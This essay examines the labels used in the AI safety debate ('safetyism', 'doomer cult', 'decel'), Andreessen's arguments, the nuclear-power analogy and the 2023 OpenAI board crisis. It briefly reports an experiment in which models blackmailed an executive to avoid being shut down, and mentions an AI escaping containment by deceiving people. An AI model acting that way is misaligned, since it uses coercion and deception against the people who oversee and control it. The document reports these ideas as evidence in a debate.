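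The remark about evil misses the point of the story. As Häggström explains, the paperclip maximizer illustrates the idea that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The machine doesn't hate people, but it has another use for the materials they need to live. AI safety researchers spend their careers trying to invent safety measures, so they don't assume such measures are impossible. They worry that nobody has yet shown how to make a machine safe when it is far more capable than people. Containment is a fairer challenge. Häggström answers that an AI without robots could still act in the world by deceiving or persuading people to act for it.

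Mike Solana, the editor of Pirate Wires, was more cautious in a note attached to the essay. He said he was not "a blind accelerationist" and that concern about AI was generally justified. He objected to silly scares, such as chatbots that break up marriages, and to the idea of "firebombing data centers". But he thought safetyism was "perhaps" more dangerous than anything people in the field feared.

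In *Boom*, their 2024 book about financial bubbles and technological stagnation, Hobart and Huber write that AI safetyism has become so dominant in Silicon Valley that it could "become an existential risk in itself" by holding back progress (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*). They group it with opposition to nuclear energy, fracking and space exploration, which they also consider mistakes. The claim of dominance is hard to reconcile with the fact that Silicon Valley companies were racing to release more powerful models at the time.

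Hobart and Huber's argument about existential risk is much stronger against giving up advanced AI than against delaying it. Suppose that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers together have a one in a thousand chance each year of ending civilization, and that advanced AI would remove them all. Delaying AI by ten years would then add about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI itself by more than that. Over a five-century ban, however, the same yearly risk would build up to 39 per cent.

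People who worry about AI have done this sort of weighing themselves, which they would not do if they treated safety as sacred. One contributor to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a discussion on LessWrong, pointed out that too much caution could delay AGI for a long time and leave the world in economic decline and exposed to other disasters. Another observed that most of those disasters have other remedies that don't threaten everyone's survival, so only the extra protection AI would provide should count in its favour.

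Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, also argue that safety measures could be dangerous. They reason that if every safety measure will eventually fail, each one that works for a while lets AI become more powerful, and a more powerful AI does more damage when the failure comes, just as a climber who slips near the summit falls further. Unlike Hobart and Huber, who fear that caution will stop AI from advancing, these philosophers fear that it will allow AI to advance too far, so their argument, if correct, gives no reason to develop AI faster.

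### The example of nuclear power

The strongest argument against safetyism in technology is that delay can kill people too, and nuclear power is the usual example. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power causes about 0.03, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaced the same amount of electricity from an average coal plant, it would prevent about 200 deaths a year, so an extra safety review that took two years would have to save about 400 lives to justify the wait. The number would be lower if the reactor replaced a cleaner coal plant, but the delay would still lead to deaths.

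A regulator can easily ignore the harm done by delay. If an agency approves a reactor and it melts down, everyone knows whom to blame. But if the agency spends two more years on the paperwork, the people who die from coal smoke in the meantime don't know that a reactor could have saved them, and neither do their families. Officials can end up ignoring this harm just by responding to the blame they are likely to get, even if they aren't cowards and don't want power.

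Supporters of fast AI development expect the same thing to happen again. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* lists nuclear power, new medicines and high-speed transport among fields that have stagnated, and compares regulation to a spider's web that lies in wait for entrepreneurs. But regulators can hold back progress without meaning to. An AI agency that was blamed for every accident and got no credit for diseases cured sooner would probably be too cautious even if everyone who worked there loved technology.

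Nuclear power's good safety record is partly a result of regulation. Sofia Guerra, a safety specialist who supports nuclear energy, says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that it is safe "because we make it safe", through licensing and learning from whatever goes wrong. Guerra and Khlaaf have also written a report on attempts to loosen nuclear safety rules so that new plants can power AI sooner. The figures for deaths per terawatt-hour come from a strictly regulated industry, so they don't show how many people a lightly regulated one would have killed. They do suggest that some of the later rules led to more deaths than they prevented. Working out which ones requires examining each rule, and calling the rules' supporters safetyists doesn't help with that.

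### How far the campus argument applies to AI

The claim that shocks make people stronger is open to the same objection as Verdon's case for variance, because it holds only for shocks that people survive. Small amounts of peanut train an immune system, and a student who hears an offensive lecture can go to another lecture the next day. Small AI failures can be useful in the same way, but nobody would be left to benefit from one that caused human extinction.

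Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the difference in 2023 with the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet. Suppose a casino pays even money on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If a thousand gamblers each stake everything on heads ten times in a row, the group can expect to end up with about six times its starting money. Yet only about six gamblers will have any money left, because the others lose everything the first time they see tails. A gambler following the Kelly criterion would stake a fifth of their money each time, and so could lose often and keep playing. Alexander thought society should take many more chances on new technology, and that opponents of nuclear power had been wrong, but that building a technology that might kill everyone was like staking everything on one bet.

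How much this matters depends on the odds. One of Alexander's readers thought that opposing AI research makes sense if the chance of a killer AI is 50-50, but not if it is one in a million and nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilization within a century. Someone who believes the one in a million figure will naturally think the other side has a phobia, but to show this they would have to defend the figure.

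Even experts can misjudge how large a shock will be. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. Despite their skill, the fallout killed some people downwind and seriously exposed more than a thousand to radiation. Physicists were able to learn from the mistake only because the bomb's effects had a limit.

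The phobia treatment that Lukianoff and Haidt recommend in The Atlantic is also much gentler than acceleration. Their example is a woman who becomes terrified of elevators after a power cut traps her in one. A therapist has her look at an elevator from across the lobby until she calms down, then walk up to it, then press the button, and finally ride up one floor. She takes each small step only after the last has gone well. People who ask companies to test each AI model thoroughly before building a stronger one want something similar.

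The kind of harm differs as well. Lukianoff and Haidt were writing mainly about words that hurt people's feelings, which they distinguished from real threats. Warnings about AI concern deaths, and whether the person giving such a warning is thin-skinned has little bearing on it. The Atlantic essay ends with a list of distorted ways of thinking that critics of AI safety could use to diagnose their opponents. It includes "catastrophizing" and repeatedly asking "what if?" without accepting any answer, and some people who fear AI may well think this way. But people who call others safetyists can be guilty of two other distortions on the list, "mind reading", which means assuming that you know what others think without enough evidence, and "labeling", which means giving yourself or others sweeping negative traits.

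The complaint about ignored trade-offs is the one that best fits the AI debate. Anyone who wants AI slowed should be able to say what would be lost by waiting and how much delay would be too much. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and would accept a ten-year delay to halve that risk, has made a trade-off, and critics can dispute the numbers. Haidt and Lukianoff's definition much more closely fits someone who wants no advanced AI until somebody can guarantee that it is harmless, because nobody can guarantee that about any powerful technology.

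### Safety engineering without a safety bureaucracy

Jason Crawford, who writes Roots of Progress, is a technology enthusiast who rejects both camps. When readers objected to an essay in which he urged supporters of progress to acknowledge the risks of AI, he replied that he wasn't on the "safetyist" side and saw "a false dichotomy between safetyism and anti-safetyism". He used nuclear power as an example. Containment structures and other good engineering were part of the reason nobody died in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He thought the mistake was making every plant wait for approval from an agency that had no incentive to balance costs against benefits. He wanted good safety engineering for AI but no such agency, and he opposed a pause.

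One reader said he knew of nobody who wanted no safety at all, and Crawford conceded that he should have written that many people see *concern* about safety as the enemy. Another objected that safety work done in advance is futile because nobody can predict the real risks. The containment building at Three Mile Island is a good counterexample. Its designers couldn't know which valve would stick or how the operators would misread their instruments, but they knew radioactive material might escape from the reactor and built something to hold it.

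AI has no obvious equivalent yet. Engineers in the 1970s understood radiation well, whereas Häggström says that nobody has presented a convincing plan for ensuring that a superintelligent AI's goals are compatible with human ones. Crawford's position also leaves open what should happen when good engineering is expensive and a company would prefer to skip it. Someone may then have to insist on it, which is hard to do without something like an agency, a court or an insurer.

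Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, conceded more to the critics in a 2025 essay, "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI". She took her terms from *The Future and Its Enemies*, a 1998 book by the journalist Virginia Postrel, who thought the important division in politics was between dynamism and stasis rather than left and right. Dynamists trust an open-ended process in which many people try things, compete and learn from their mistakes. Supporters of stasis include reactionaries, who want to keep or restore a stable way of life, and technocrats, who welcome change if experts can direct it from the centre.

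Postrel's dynamists like simple, general rules that let people act on what they know, make binding promises and criticize one another. They dislike detailed plans for how everything should turn out. A town follows a dynamist rule when it makes shopkeepers pay for any damage they do, and chooses stasis when it decides which shops may open and what they may sell.

Toner admitted that many of the ideas popular among people who worry about AI belong to stasis, because they would leave the most advanced systems in a few hands under close control. She thought this was a serious fault because such control could itself do great harm, and she agreed with much of what Verdon and bayeslord had said about central planning. But she did not conclude that the dangers of AI were imaginary or that companies should go as fast as they can. She wanted people to look for ways to handle the dangers that would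 keep society open to experiment and criticism.

Her essay is a counterexample to the claim that all AI safetyists want a centralized approach. It also criticizes AI safety better than the word "safetyism" does, because it addresses what the proposals would do without assuming that anyone is a coward. But it is hard to find dynamist measures that are strong enough. For example, making companies pay for the damage they cause works well for faulty toasters, but it is no use after a disaster that leaves no one to sue or pay.

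### A conservative case for regulating AI

*Beyond Safetyism*, an essay by a conservative published in American Affairs in August 2025, strongly criticizes safetyism but still supports regulating AI. It blames "liberal safetyism" for the American right's hostility to AI rules. It argues that many of Donald Trump's voters saw "fear and weakness", above all during Covid, as the left's great sin of recent years. When President Biden signed an executive order on AI in 2023, they took it as another attempt to impose red tape on something frightening. Warnings of extinction reminded them of climate activists and of a pandemic that many thought officials had exaggerated.

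This explains why the label was effective in politics but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The author acknowledges this, describing experts as deeply divided on existential risk and arguing only that warnings about it, however reasonable they may be, are unlikely to produce serious policy. The author also opposes rules against biased algorithms, regarding such rules as a way to write progressive politics into software.

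It then proposes regulation on other grounds. The author argues that students use chatbots to avoid learning, that lonely people become attached to machines that flatter them, that chatbots make up facts, and that it is unclear who is responsible when one does harm. In the author's view, most of these problems come from making AI seem like a friendly person, and children are the most vulnerable to them, so the law should keep children away from chatbots unless a parent or teacher agrees. Companies often say already that their products are not for young children but do little to check ages. The author answers the objection that children need to practise with AI by pointing out that people learn to drive perfectly well without starting at the age of eight.

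The author also uses the nuclear example against accelerationists, who often say that America can't be cautious while it is racing China. During the Cold War, the author argues, the United States was in a far more frightening race and still did not let every entrepreneur with wealthy backers open a weapons laboratory. It also kept civilian nuclear power "on quite a tight leash". Hobart and Huber regard that restriction as the great mistake, but this author thinks it is how a confident country handles a dangerous technology. The essay's description of the bomb tests as taking place over uninhabited atolls is too generous, because fallout from Castle Bravo reached people living on other atolls.

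Age limits would do nothing about an AI that escaped human control, as the author admits, and would irritate some adults. Critics could easily call them safetyist, since they are meant to protect the young from emotional harm, but the reasoning is close to Lukianoff and Haidt's. Children learn to deal with other people through "long and often bruising experience", the author argues, and a chatbot that always agrees with them spares them that experience. The author also cites Haidt's work on the damage that smartphones do to teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argued that adults protect children too much in the real world and too little online.

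## "Doomer cult": the charge that AI safety is a religion

Calling people a "doomer cult" implies that they can't be reasoned with, because members of cults believe whatever their group believes. Calling someone a "decel" or a "safetyist" implies a desire for control or fear, but not an inability to listen to reason. Marc Andreessen made the cult charge at length in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 6 June 2023, a week after leaders of the main AI laboratories signed the statement on the risk of extinction. He called the fear of AI an apocalypse cult and a cover for companies seeking protection from competitors.

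### Who joined "doomer" to "cult"

The older phrase is "doomsday cult", which the sociologist John Lofland used as the title of a 1966 book. Lofland had studied a few early American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. They lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers now live, and expected God to restore the world by 1967.

People who worry about AI had heard the comparison long before Andreessen made it. In a 2007 essay, "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", Yudkowsky warned his readers about the danger of becoming one. After Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, Perkins, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, complained there of "a doomsday cult style of thought" and predicted that it would lead to terrorism against AI hardware or the people who work on it.

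Several people probably came up with "doomer cult" independently, since it is so close to "doomsday cult". Andreessen probably did more than anyone else to connect "doomer" and "cult" in readers' minds. In his passage on cults, he blames a cult for the "AI risk doomers" who sound so extreme, though he does not use the exact phrase "doomer cult".

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, called AI doomsayers "apocalyptic cults" while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he and the researcher François Chollet worried that people who heard the warnings might become anxious or depressed and stop looking for solutions. That worry is reasonable, but it is separate from whether the warnings are true.

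### Andreessen's argument about extinction

Andreessen begins with what AI could do for people, from a patient tutor for every child to new medicines. He says the public debate is so fearful because every important technology since electric lighting has set off a moral panic, which inflates a concern that may be legitimate into hysteria. He concedes that new technologies often do harm, and that when people call for regulation, it isn't enough to "impugn their motives". He promises to consider their arguments on the merits.

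His main argument against the fear of extinction is that it rests on a category error. Animals fight to survive because evolution made them that way, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks people who fear extinction what their testable hypothesis is, what would prove it false, and how anyone would know that danger was close. He says the only answer he gets is that nobody can prove extinction won't happen. Because he finds the position so unscientific, and because some people who hold it would accept airstrikes on data centres, he says he will question their motives, which he would "normally not do".

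Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster doesn't settle much, because a machine can do harm without being alive or having wants like a person's. It only needs to be good at choosing actions that lead to some result, as a chess program does when it beats a human player. The critic Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, pointed out that Andreessen describes AI as "infinitely compassionate" when he discusses tutors and as mere code when he discusses risks. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen had called people names instead of answering the question.

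The demand for a testable hypothesis is a better argument. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, and a group that answers every failed expectation with "not yet" deserves suspicion. Two years later, three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, made a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They added that critics who accuse them of destroying the world have no standard argument that anyone could reply to.

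But researchers can test parts of the argument now. If AI systems never deceived people or resisted being replaced, the case for worry would be much weaker. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies the job of handling email at an imaginary firm, and some of them blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down. An experiment in an artificial setting can't show that AI will kill everyone, but it is the kind of evidence Andreessen asked for, and it counts against his claim that software can't behave as if it had goals. His prediction that AI will save the world is no easier to test in advance than the prediction that it will kill everyone.

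### Vanity, money and belief

Andreessen offers three motives. The first is self-importance. When the physicist Robert Oppenheimer expressed guilt about the atomic bomb, his colleague John von Neumann remarked that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Andreessen thinks people who build AI while warning about it are boasting in the same way, which would explain why they keep building it. This may be true of some executives, but it fits less well with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google a month earlier to speak freely.

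The second motive is money. Andreessen says AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links to a Stanford report and found that the researchers had described many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

Andreessen's third explanation is cult belief. He writes that California has had thousands of cults and names several, including EST, which sold self-improvement seminars, and the Peoples Temple, more than 900 of whose members died at Jonestown in 1978. He says that many cults are harmless but that some end in violence and death. He doesn't say which kind the AI risk cult is, so readers could take it to be either.

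A person who warns about AI only for the money is not a true believer, so the two motives must belong to different people. Andreessen says this too, but doesn't estimate how many people have each motive. In a later post, he separated leaders from followers. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes him describing an "inner party" that runs a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" and an "outer party" of young people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives. He was reacting to an offer of a free month-long residency for people who make videos about the dangers of AI. This version is more consistent, but supporting it would require evidence that the leaders don't believe what they say. In 2023 he had written of the true believers, "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it".

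### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's case against regulation depends more on an image he borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle than on the charge that AI safety is a cult. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalled going to work for the government hoping to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew plenty, and that companies were sometimes afraid he would get rid of expensive rules. He explained that a rule can protect a company from its competitors. In his example, Baptists support a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because they can sell illegal liquor while the bars are shut.

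Andreessen moved the example to Prohibition and applied it to AI. His Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few large companies and kept out start-ups. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, but he says those banks are now much larger. Andreessen says the argument holds "even when the Baptists are right", so it deserves an answer from people who urge caution.

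Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* explains that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. His best example is a 1977 law that made every new coal-fired power plant install equipment to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Environmentalists celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because their customers now had less reason to switch to cleaner coal. In AI, a rule that made every developer employ a large legal department would suit the biggest companies very well. A rule that applied only to the most expensive models would give them much less protection from start-ups.

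However, the image cannot show that a rule is bad. Companies that make child car seats profit from laws that require them, but the seats still save children's lives. Yandle's theory is that regulations last when both groups want them, so a good rule that lasts will probably have some bootleggers behind it.

Andreessen also stretches the comparison when he says that anyone with a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard a Baptist minister is a bootlegger, since his congregation pays him to preach against drink. A salary does give a researcher some reason to exaggerate, but the researcher doesn't gain customers when a start-up closes. Opponents of regulation have interests too, and Andreessen's firm invests in the start-ups that AI rules might burden. The host of Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* said he mostly avoided interviewing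 venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk one's book", or promote their own investments, but he made an exception for Andreessen, who had opinions about nearly everything.

### "We have enemies"

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) widened the attack in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for six decades, under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He thus groups people who fear extinction with people who want less pollution and bank employees who check loans. His many other enemies include central planning, monopolies, universities that have lost touch with the world, and "deceleration".

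He says that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. But he then says that people "captured" by the ideas suffer from resentment, bitterness and rage, and that techno-optimists must help them out of their "labyrinth of pain". In June he had instead described worried people as vain, paid or brainwashed. None of these descriptions allows for someone who has simply looked at the evidence and reached a different conclusion.

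The list made the manifesto less persuasive. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes Andreessen's claim that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and says he would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped there. His firm has not disowned the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which the two business partners discuss it.

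The manifesto also sounds much more like a religious text than most writing about AI safety does. Andreessen writes that he is "here to bring the good news", and many of his sentences begin "We believe", as in a creed. The manifesto ends with an invitation to join and a list of "patron saints", starting with the Twitter accounts of Verdon and bayeslord. Some of this is surely a joke, but it shows that a religious tone is weak evidence that a movement is a religion.

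### What makes a movement apocalyptic

As evidence of a cult, Andreessen cites Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, adding his own words in brackets. The definition describes a group that expects a fundamental transformation of society [the arrival of AI], thinks only dramatic events can change the world [AI bans, airstrikes], and looks forward to a purified world in which believers are rewarded.

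Much of this would fit any serious warning. Suppose some residents of a valley believe that the dam above it is about to burst. They expect a transformation (the flood), want something dramatic (draining the reservoir), and are a small and dedicated group. They could still be right about the dam. Andreessen's comparison is weakest when it comes to the ending. In his account, the purified world is one with "AI bans", which would look much like the world of a few years ago, and the believers' reward is that others would at least admit they had been right. But if they are right about extinction and nobody listens, they will die with everyone else.

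The historian Norman Cohn defined millenarian movements more strictly in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957). They expect a salvation that the faithful will share, that will come soon and on earth, and that will transform life completely with supernatural help. People who only fear AI don't expect salvation. But some people who fear AI also hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would end disease and poverty, and perhaps death, within their lifetimes. Apart from the supernatural help, that hope is quite close to Cohn's description. The comparison with religion therefore fits the movement's hopes better than its fears, and accelerationists share many of those hopes.

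Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* also compares warnings of AI doom with older prophecies, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But even Andreessen says that the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, probably helped people take new dangers seriously, because fire can burn down a city.

### Leaders, dates and dissent

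Most scholars of religion regard "cult" as an insult and speak of "new religious movements" instead. Researchers who have studied closed or apocalyptic groups still describe some common features. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton looked for a charismatic leader whom members worship. Lofland and Rodney Stark found that people became committed converts when they formed close ties inside the group and had few left outside it. Some groups also set a date for the end of the world and, when the date passes, have to explain why the world didn't end. Thousands of followers of the preacher William Miller, for example, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844.

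Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate for a leader. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* describes his following as "cult-like", and some of his admirers treat his writings as an authority. When a member reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated the complaint about evidence years earlier. But plenty of people who share his worry reject his conclusions. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, why he would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. Readers made his post one of the highest-rated on the site.

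Yudkowsky has also changed his mind about the central question. According to the New Statesman (2025), he was first ecstatic about superhuman intelligence, then thought it dangerous but possible to align with human values, and finally gave up on aligning it. A team at OpenAI adopted his second view and pursued it after he had given it up. This doesn't fit the cult charge well, because a prophet's followers don't usually keep a doctrine he has abandoned and go to work for the people he wants to stop.

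The movement has never agreed on a date for doom, so it has had no equivalent of the Great Disappointment of Miller's followers. That only partly helps its defenders, because a prophecy without a date is harder to disprove. Many people who worry about AI state a probability instead. Yudkowsky has put the chance of doom at about 99 per cent, while some people worry about a chance of only a few per cent. These people think doom probably won't happen, whereas few members of a church think its main doctrine is probably false. *Some reasons to not say doomer* recounts how its writer had assumed that the word meant someone above 80 per cent, then asked people at a party and found that they disagreed.

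Leaving the movement is easier for some people than for others. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu had all worked at Epoch AI, a research group that gets much of its money from funders worried about AI risk, before founding a company that many of their former allies condemn. They lost some goodwill but kept their careers, and their former allies still debate what they write. Leaving must be much harder for someone in Berkeley whose employer, housemates and friends all share the same fear. That situation resembles what Lofland and Stark described, and it is the part of the cult charge that people in the movement have most reason to take seriously.

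The charge doesn't explain why scientists who never lived that way came to similar conclusions. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had long careers in ordinary universities and laboratories. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Scientists can be drawn into cults, and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained chemists, but it recruited them in person, while Hinton and Bengio came to their views mostly through their own work on the technology.

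Defenders of effective altruism sometimes answer the charge with a joke. In a Fortune (2025) article about David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", one defender, Adelstein, said he would like to see a cult that saves 50,000 lives a year. As an argument this is poor, because a group can do much good and still mistreat its members.

### Abuse and violence at the edges

Some groups close to the movement have harmed people. Andreessen's passage on cults links to a 2021 LessWrong post in which a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described secrecy, intense fear about AI and several mental breakdowns, including her own. Other members disputed parts of her account, and the argument ran to hundreds of comments on the movement's main forum. The post and its comments are evidence that the problem is real and that members can complain about it in public.

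The worst case is the Zizians, a small group named after a blogger called Ziz. Authorities have linked people in or near the group to several killings between 2022 and 2025, including that of a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Ziz had spent time among Bay Area rationalists and shared their fear of AI, but later turned against them. In 2019, police arrested Ziz and three others during a protest at a rationalist retreat. The group combined radical veganism with theories about the two halves of the brain. None of the killings appears to have been an attempt to stop AI.

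The Zizians deserve the name "cult" far more than the movement they left. A community that tells people the world may end and praises them for following arguments to strange conclusions should expect to attract some who are vulnerable or dangerous. It therefore has good reason to look after its members and warn others about abusive groups, but this risk doesn't justify blaming thousands of people for crimes they had no part in.

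Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that this history matters because people from the community are now asking the public to trust them about AI. His argument is reasonable where they ask for trust, such as when they want to run an institution that oversees AI companies, but weaker where anyone can check their work. Duncan's section titles include "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles", but also "Dissent among Yudkowsky's faithful".

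### A word that everyone uses

Critics on the left use "cult" mainly for people who want to build superintelligence. In September 2026 Maréchal described an "AI cult" of billionaires who think machines will solve all human problems, people will upload their minds to computers, and "posthumans" will eventually replace our species. She says that belief in imminent superintelligence helped sell shares in Musk's SpaceX, and that the cult aims to replace human labour and democracy. She draws on the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and on Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping philosophies, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism.

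Andreessen describes a cult that wants to stop the machine, while Maréchal describes one that wants to build it. Both think the machine the cult believes in is a fantasy. Some of the beliefs Maréchal describes, such as uploading minds, do resemble religious hopes of eternal life. But she also says the idea that AI is the most transformative technology of all time is rooted in these beliefs, and many people hold that view for ordinary economic reasons. Andreessen comes close to it himself when he writes that AI may be the most important thing civilization has ever created, so by Maréchal's standard he would be at least partly a believer.

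Other critics apply the charge to both sides. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, calls rationalists "an eschatological movement", meaning one concerned with the end of the world, and says that some of them await a "Machine God" with hope and others with terror. The article quoted in *The Religion of Techno Optimism* makes a similar charge against effective accelerationists, saying they accept only people who won't "question the faith". Verdon gave critics support for the comparison by describing e/acc on Twitter as "a meta-religion" and "a form of spirituality", though he also called it "not a cult".

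In November 2026, a week after Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, two columnists called the company a cult or cultish within a day of each other. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, wrote for the conservative Blaze Media that Anthropic had spread exaggerated fears of AI to win rules that suited it, which would make its founders both cultists and bootleggers. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, wrote for The New World, a British magazine, that the company made "pious claims" about preventing an AI apocalypse while bringing one closer.

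## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, people blamed decels and effective altruists within days, before anyone outside the company knew the reason. A law firm has since reviewed the decision, and three of the four directors who made it have given their own accounts. These sources make it easier than usual to check what the labels implied about people's motives.

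### Five days

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI had begun as a non-profit, whose board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Four of the board's six members voted against Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, the policy researcher who later wrote about dynamism. According to Quillette (2023), they dismissed him on a video call without Greg Brockman, the chairman and a long-standing ally of Altman.

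The board put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge, and on Sunday replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit. By Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter urging the board to resign, according to Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023). Sutskever signed it too and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. When Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," in an exchange that later came out in court (Fortune, 2026). On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley resigned, but D'Angelo kept his seat.

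### Who blamed decels and effective altruists

The board did not explain what Altman had been less than candid about, so others suggested reasons. On Friday night the technology reporter Kara Swisher wrote that Altman's commercial plans and "the speed of development" had been at odds with the more cautious non-profit side. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* repeated this and her sources' view that a product event on 6 November had been the turning point. The idea that the two sides fought over speed therefore began with reporting, though from unnamed sources, and Swisher did not call anyone a decel.

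Accelerationists added the labels over the weekend. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday, Fortune reported the next day (Lichtenberg, 2023, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*). Verdon, still anonymous as Beff Jezos, wrote that this had always been the plan of effective altruists and doomers: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He advised founders to choose directors friendly to e/acc. According to Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’*, Andreessen also shared posts that presented Altman's dismissal as a victory for "safetyists", "doomers" and "decels".

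The explanation reached more outlets on Monday 20 November. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece for The Information, Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication. As an early investor in OpenAI, he had money at stake. In *Sam Altman Wants AGI as Fast as Possible*, published on his website, Miessler (2023) wrote that believers in existential risk and effective altruism had removed Altman. He borrowed the terms "Accelerators" and "Decelerators" from the investor Balaji Srinivasan. In *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, published in Fortune, Roberts (2023) connected the affair with Sam Bankman-Fried's disgrace a year earlier. Axios attributed the dismissal to a "culture clash" over the pace of AI development, without using a hostile label.

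TechCrunch's guide to the vocabulary came out the same day and was much milder. The passage that Cambridge Dictionary later quoted calls decels a group of "tech folks who matter in the AI debate", a description that does not suggest they were infiltrators.

The theory persisted after Altman's return. *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (Jayakumar, 2023) preserves the summary of a Wall Street Journal article. The summary presented the firing as a sign of effective altruism's influence and its belief that AI "must slow down". On 26 November, *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (Orlowski, 2023) said in Spiked that the board consisted of "EA enthusiasts".

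The harshest version came from Solana, the editor who in April had called concern about AI generally justified. In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, a Pirate Wires article from the week of Altman's return, he wrote that "a handful of decel cult members" had taken over the non-profit and tried to cripple the company to save the world from an evil AI god. He also suggested that Toner and McCauley had a conflict of interest, because a funder they were connected to had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and argued that directors with no financial stake must have been seeking status among effective altruists. These motives could coexist, but he offered little evidence for choosing among them. He also asked whether the technology industry's instant support for Altman was "our own cult, perhaps".

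### Counting the votes

The effective altruist explanation had some basis. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the movement, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted. But they had only two of the six votes and could not have dismissed Altman without D'Angelo and Sutskever.

The journalist Garrison Lovely examined the directors individually in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. None of the long-standing effective altruists he asked thought D'Angelo was one of them. Toner had been mentioned 87 times on the movement's main forum and McCauley 24 times, but D'Angelo never. The news site Semafor had described Sutskever's views as broadly sympathetic to effective altruism. Lovely objected that if worrying about extinction was enough, the description would also fit Alan Turing, who worried about superintelligent machines long before the movement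 existed. OpenAI had said before the crisis that none of its directors were effective altruists, which Lovely considered false.

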